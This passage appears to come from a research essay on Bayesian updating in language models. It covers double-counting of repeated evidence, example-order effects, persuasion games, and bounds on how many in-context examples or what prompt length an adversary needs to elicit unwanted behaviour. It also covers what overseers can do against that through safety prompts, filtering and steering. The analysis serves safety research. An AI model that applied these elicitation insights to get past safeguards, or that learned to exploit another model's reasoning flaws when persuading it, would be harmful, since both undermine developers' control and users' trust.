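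One possible cause is that a model counts its own first opinion again as evidence. Counting a belief of 0.7 twice gives 0.84, and counting one of 0.3 twice gives 0.16, so the two beliefs move further apart. But M would also be positive if a model started out overly cautious and then reached a firmer answer that was justified. In forecasting, setups with larger M made less accurate predictions, which suggests that initial caution isn't the whole explanation.

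Noise in the ratings can't easily explain positive values of M, because noise lowers M. A belief that is rated too high by chance will usually get a lower rating next time. If true beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the ratings add noise of 0.1, M would be −0.2 even if no belief changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a correction that uses an even earlier reading of the belief to estimate the slope.

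The score also leaves out the constant in the equation. If repetition raised every belief by the same amount, M would be zero even though the change would be predictable. A test for double-counting therefore needs to check the average change as well as the slope.

### How much example order costs

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models' sensitivity to the order of independent examples rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that what matters in practice is how much less accurate it makes the predictions. They measure this with log loss, another name for −ln p, mostly in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). A predictor that correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a log loss of 1 bit per flip.

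After 256 results from a simulated coin, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian program's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any predicted probability from reaching zero. After only a few results, the models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies.

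Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to the position numbers that mark each token's place. Restarting the numbering at each example reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold, though it made the predictions slightly worse. In a control task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. A model unaffected by order would therefore fail at tasks where order matters.

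On 1,200 exam questions, averaging the predictions over 16 orders of the examples reduced the log loss by only 0.0023 nats, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were answered wrong in every order. Order mattered more when the prompt contained passages of evidence, where averaging reduced Qwen's loss by 0.104 nats per token.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Falck and colleagues argue that models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, while Chlon and colleagues argue that models' predictions are nearly as good on average as if they did. But a small average loss doesn't protect against someone who chooses the order of the examples. Chlon and colleagues prove an inequality under which a loss of 0.020 bits still allows predictions under two random orders to differ typically by up to 0.17 in probability.

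Neither approach would detect double-counting. In Chlon and colleagues' coin tests, every flip is independent, so a reader who always assumes independence makes no mistake. In Falck and colleagues' test, the model draws new results from its own predictions, and a reader who assumes independence is still consistent by its own assumptions. A model could pass both tests and still move to 0.92 after reading one report four times. Experiments that state which reports are copies measure the error directly. Shao and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and found the error in some current models but not in others.

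### Models as the audience in persuasion games

Researchers have begun to use language models as both persuader and audience in the kind of game Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. Before running its main experiments, *Information Bargaining* (2025) screened five models on 62 versions of these games with known solutions. Only two, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave answers that matched the theory closely enough.

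Models may also get help from the instructions. One prompt in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes the setting, states that the receiver observes how the sender generates signals, and instructs the model to update by Bayes' rule. Success under these conditions shows that a model can simulate a Bayesian, but not that it would recognise the sender's strategy in an ordinary document.

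Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one model try to shift the position of another, Llama-3.1-8B, over one or more rounds of debate about real controversies. Stronger persuaders such as DeepSeek-R1 achieved larger shifts. Cheng and You also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for successful persuasion, which made it much more persuasive, including against audiences it had not trained with.

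To check whether Llama was a suitable audience, 45 people judged its reactions in 149 conversations. They generally found that its beliefs moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But people often double-count overlapping reports themselves, so their approval is a poor test for double-counting. A persuader rewarded only for results may also learn to exploit the audience's mistakes instead of choosing informative evidence. That skill would carry over to other models that make the same mistakes.

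A persuader could exploit such an audience by changing how evidence is presented as well as by copying it. Li and colleagues compared records and summaries of coin tosses that led a model to the same estimate. In five of the six models they ran themselves, the same 16 new tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. A persuader who knew which form made a model's estimate harder to change could use that form without changing the evidence.

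A persuasion game with a language model as the audience could test the averaging rule. The experimenter would tell the model the prior probability that each claim is true, decide at random with that probability whether it is true, and let the persuader repeat reports but not invent or hide them. If the model's average final belief differed from the prior by more than chance would explain, the limits for a Bayesian audience would not apply to that model.

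## How far an adversary or an overseer can move a model

For a Bayesian audience, the μ/p bound limits a persuader's chance of success whatever evidence the persuader gathers. The bound doesn't hold for a model that double-counts evidence, so the table compares three results that could replace it. Two give the developer some protection, but the existence result guarantees success to an adversary, someone who writes part of the prompt to bring out behaviour the developer doesn't want.

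| Result | Main premise | Promise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bound | The log-odds follow a fitted curve | The behaviour stays unlikely, on average, below a set number of examples | Prompts chosen for their effect |
| Structural bound | The prompt repeats one text word for word | Some answers hold against any large number of copies | New wording, arguments and further turns |
| Existence result | The model contains a distinct, badly behaved component | Some prompt of a known length brings the behaviour out | Whether shorter prompts are safe |

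### A budget of examples

A developer could treat the crossover point from the formula of Bigelow and colleagues as a budget of examples and keep every prompt below it. But a behaviour that occurs just under half the time is hardly safe, so the budget should depend on how much risk the developer accepts. For an accepted probability p, it is

N = ((log-odds of p − b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

where b is the starting log-odds, γ sets how strongly examples count, and α is the discount on later ones. The table uses invented values of −8, 0.8 and 0.5.

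| Accepted probability | Most examples allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 52 |
| 1% | 18 |
| 0.1% | 1 |

Even a 1% success rate per attempt may be too high if the adversary can try repeatedly. A hundred independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

A budget is most useful for behaviours that haven't yet appeared in tests, where the developer has to extrapolate. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours they expected the models to show almost every time by 128 examples, so their data usually included the crossover. In the invented case, a developer who stopped testing at 25 examples would see the behaviour 1.8% of the time and might think it rare, even though it would occur 96% of the time at 200 examples.

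The estimate then depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose tests show that 25 examples raise the log-odds from −8 to −4, halfway to zero. Any curve of this form that passes through both points has its crossover at

25 × 2^(1/(1−α))

examples. That is 79 if α is 0.4, 100 if it is 0.5 and 141 if it is 0.6. With no discount it is 50, and a cautious developer could use this figure, since the crossover can't come earlier unless later examples count for more than earlier ones. Nothing guarantees that they won't.

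Choosing a different formula can matter even more. The laws that Arora and colleagues compared on small models differed much more in how well they extrapolated than in how well they fit the data. With larger models, the researchers used only the first 90% of the context window because many models got worse near its end, and none of the laws describes that decline.

A budget of examples also doesn't account for the rest of the prompt. If a change in framing raised the starting log-odds from −8 to −6, the crossover would fall from 100 examples to 56. Bigelow and colleagues confirmed that activation steering adds to the log-odds in this way, but they didn't test whether arguments or instructions do.

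Longer context windows make the budget harder to keep. At 50 tokens per example, 100 examples would fill a 5,000-token window but take up only 0.5% of a million-token window. A developer can still cap input length, but a strict cap would keep ordinary users from benefiting from more examples. In the geography task described earlier, accuracy nearly tripled between 10 and 100 examples.

### Training that delays a behaviour

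Training can lower a behaviour's starting log-odds, and eliciting it then takes more examples. But if the total evidence keeps growing without limit as examples are added, the log-odds eventually reach zero from any finite starting point. The table shows how many examples this takes for three starting points, with γ fixed at 0.8.

| Starting log-odds | Crossover with α = 0.5 | Crossover with no discount |
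|---|---|---|
| −4 | 25 | 5 |
| −8 | 100 | 10 |
| −16 | 400 | 20 |

The same training therefore achieves much more if the model discounts later examples. To remove the crossover, training would have to change how the model responds to examples, so that the log-odds level off below zero.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, and their results suggest that this training mainly delayed the effect of examples in the prompt. The trained version also generally learned better from examples, except on a set of unsafe requests. Training that improves learning in general could therefore shorten the delay for unwanted behaviours that it doesn't specifically target.

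### Answers that copies cannot flip

When the limiting logit gap of Hu and colleagues favours the original answer, it offers protection that, unlike a budget, doesn't depend on keeping the prompt short.

The guarantee applies to a very large number of copies, so a smaller number could still flip the answer before more copies flip it back. Metales and colleagues' tests suggest this can happen, since acceptance rose and then fell as copies were added. A developer would therefore have to check intermediate numbers of copies as well as the limit.

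Rewording the repeated sentence changes the limit. The theorem covers any block of text that repeats exactly, even one containing ten paraphrases of a claim, so the output would still settle, but perhaps on a different answer. An adversary who can choose the text needs only one version that works. If each of 20 versions had an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

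The theorem does not cover new arguments, which in experiments by Geng and colleagues moved larger models than the ones Hu and colleagues tested. The cases were moral dilemmas and requests that two models had disagreed about helping with, so many had no clearly right answer. An answer backed by a firm fact might be harder to change.

Hu and colleagues compared their predictions with four existing test sets for persuasion and for excessive agreement with users. To see whether pressure builds up, they divided the rate of misled answers at the fifth step by the rate at the first. On two of the sets, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Falcon3-3B had by far the highest ratios, all above 2.5, yet they had predicted smaller shifts for these two models than for the other four. Hu and colleagues describe the trends as broadly consistent apart from a few cases. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the two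 models only narrowly favored their original answers, so a small shift could flip them.

The theorem's assumptions put an upper limit on the logit gap, which also applies when the examples are distinct. A model's probability for an answer can therefore never reach 1, and a power law that approaches certainty must eventually stop holding. If there are two possible answers and the gap can't exceed 10, −ln p can't fall below 0.000045. A power law with C = 2, α = 0.5 and no floor would reach that value only after about 1.9 billion examples. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, starting from −4 with the other values as before, would reach a gap of 10 after about 306 examples, well within current context windows. The limit doesn't stop examples from making the right answer very unlikely, since a gap of 10 in favour of the wrong answer makes the wrong answer almost certain.

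### When some prompt must succeed

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied when a prompt that brings out an unwanted behaviour must exist. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some quality, such as politeness. They then describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component:

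P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

Here w is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The theorem needs two further assumptions:

- The bad component's average score stays at or below some negative value, whatever the prompt.
- In text from the bad component, each new sentence favours that component over the good one by more than g in log-odds, on average.

Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of that negative value. The theorem guarantees one with a length of

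(1/g) × [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences. This works because evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. The bad component starts at about −ln(1/w), and each suitable sentence adds about g.

The required length grows slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer. If g is 5 and ε is 0.1, a component with a weight w of one in a million needs about 3.5 sentences. Cutting the weight by another factor of a million raises this to only 6.3. Wolf and colleagues estimate that, for Llama models, ln(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and g is between 5 and 20, which gives a length of one to seven sentences for the same ε.

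The theorem doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that some answers never flip. They fix the text and vary the number of copies, whereas the theorem applies to an adversary who can choose any text. Extra copies may also add little evidence in Wolf and colleagues' model, because once a sentence is in the prompt, another copy may be about equally likely under both components.

### What the theorem leaves open

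Wolf and colleagues write in their abstract that prompts exist that can trigger any behaviour with a "finite probability", but their theorem is narrower. A model that uses the softmax gives every possible text some probability, so a probability above zero can't be enough on its own. For example, if a model produces a rude sentence one time in a thousand whatever the prompt contains, no prompt can make it ruder. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the model has no component that keeps producing rude text.

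Whether real models contain such components is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract them, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. In their test, the behaviour of Llama 2 13B chat changed after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated. The detailed tests covered two behaviours in one family of older models.

Arora and colleagues' later law uses the same kind of mixture, with tasks as the components, so its fit to larger models is consistent with the theorem's assumption but doesn't confirm it. Bigelow and colleagues' discount suggests that evidence from examples builds up more slowly than the theorem assumes. Wolf and colleagues say they can relax their second assumption to let g shrink as the prompt gets longer, which may make the required length grow faster.

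Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard, since an adversary needs a longer prompt to move a better-trained model. But their formula can't set such a limit, because it gives a length at which some prompt is sure to succeed, and they acknowledge that shorter prompts may also work. The formula also covers only the next sentence, so a longer harmful answer would need a separate analysis.

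Safety training may lower w but raise g. Wolf and colleagues found that g was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that training may make unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from normal behaviour. The bad component overtakes the good one after about ln(1/w)/g sentences. If training raised ln(1/w) from 5 to 25 and g from 1 to 5, this would still take five sentences, even though the unprompted model would show the behaviour far less often.

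### Instructions and good examples from an overseer

An overseer, like an adversary, acts through the prompt, writing part of it to keep the model's behaviour within bounds. Wolf and colleagues' second theorem covers a model that reads a preset passage of good behaviour before the adversary's text. It requires stronger assumptions, including a limit on how much each good sentence can favour the good component. The guaranteed length then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the preset passage. With their estimates for one behaviour and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, ten preset sentences add about 20 sentences to that length, and a hundred add about 162.

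These figures overstate what an overseer can count on, because they too describe a length that is sure to be enough. In the Llama 2 experiment, the default safety prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence.

In a conversation, the model's own replies also become part of the prompt. A well-behaved reply is further evidence for the good component, so the amount of adversarial text that guarantees the adversary's success grows as the model writes more. By the same logic, a bad reply that stays in the conversation would help the adversary.

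An overseer can also generate several answers and keep the best one. In Wolf and colleagues' model, choosing among n answers adds ln(n)/g sentences to the guaranteed length. If g is 5, generating a thousand answers adds only 1.4 sentences.

If the discount for repeated examples also applies to good ones, each additional good example has less effect. With γ at 0.8 and α at 0.5, the first 64 lower the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour by 6.4 and the next 64 by only 2.7. Bigelow and colleagues' prompts always showed one behaviour, so it isn't clear what happens when a prompt contains both good and bad examples. Together, 125 bad examples and 100 good ones would raise the log-odds by 0.9 if the discount applied to each set separately, but by 4.0 if the examples first cancelled one for one and the discount applied to the 25 left over. To find out how many good examples are enough, an overseer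 would have to test mixed prompts.

Hu and colleagues' theorem also applies to copies of an instruction. The effect of adding copies levels off, and if the unwanted answer is still more likely at the limit, more copies won't help. Too many copies would also take attention away from the user's question, which could make the model worse at its task.

A few reminders may still help in a long conversation, because an instruction given only at the start tends to lose its share of attention as other text builds up. Repeating the instruction at regular intervals can maintain that share. The benefit depends on the model, since some models may have attention heads that weight instructions heavily wherever they appear.

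The experiments described earlier on repeated prompts and added instructions had mixed results, and none repeated a safety instruction throughout a long conversation. A direct test could keep the conversation length fixed, vary the number of safety reminders, and compare each set of reminders with an equal amount of neutral text.

### Who controls the context

Several parties usually write a model's context. The developer often supplies the opening instructions, users write messages, and searches bring in text by strangers. Much of the rest is the model's own earlier answers. An adversary may control only one of these sources but can often see the result and try again. An overseer usually writes the standing instructions before knowing what will follow.

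An overseer who controls the software around the model has an advantage, because they can remove text as well as add it. Removing text worked far better than adding an instruction in Gumaan's tests with failed commands, and it also restored many correct answers in Dutta and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.2 3B. Both experiments used small models, but they suggest that an overseer should consider removing misleading text before adding reminders. However, a filter may also remove something the model needs.

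Whoever runs the model can also steer its internal vectors, which someone who only writes prompts can't do. Wolf and colleagues recommend research on such methods for this reason. But steering worked regularly only up to a strength of −3 at most on Bigelow and colleagues' main traits. In the earlier example with a crossover at 25 examples, that strength would move the crossover to about 156. Moving it to 1,000 would take a strength of about −10.7, which is far outside that range. If the model is open, an adversary can also run it and steer it in the opposite direction.

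### Why an average doesn't limit the worst case

The fitted curves describe averages over random prompts, but an adversary can search for an unusually effective one. Suppose that among prompts of the same length and with the same number of examples, the log-odds of a behaviour are normally distributed with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The average probability of the behaviour is then about 4%, but someone who tries 1,000 of these prompts can expect the most effective one to have log-odds of about 0.86, or a probability of 0.70.

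The choice of persuasion technique has a similar effect. Geng and colleagues tested five techniques and found that Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in an average of 23.4% of cases. The rate was 15.1% with cues about what elites think and 29.3% with appeals to empathy. GPT-5 responded most to relevant information and least to appeals to values. A persuader who knows which technique works best on a model can therefore change its position more often than average. Choosing a technique for each question may work better still, if the best technique varies by question.

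If a developer tries 3,000 random prompts and none causes a failure, the failure rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%. This is weak evidence about how the model will respond to a prompt that someone searched for. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test. A search for effective prompts can show that the worst case is at least as bad as what it finds, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

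The μ/p bound holds for any evidence the persuader could gather because it follows from how a Bayesian updates. A developer can get a similarly strong guarantee by filtering out copies before the model reads the prompt, but only against copies that the filter recognises.
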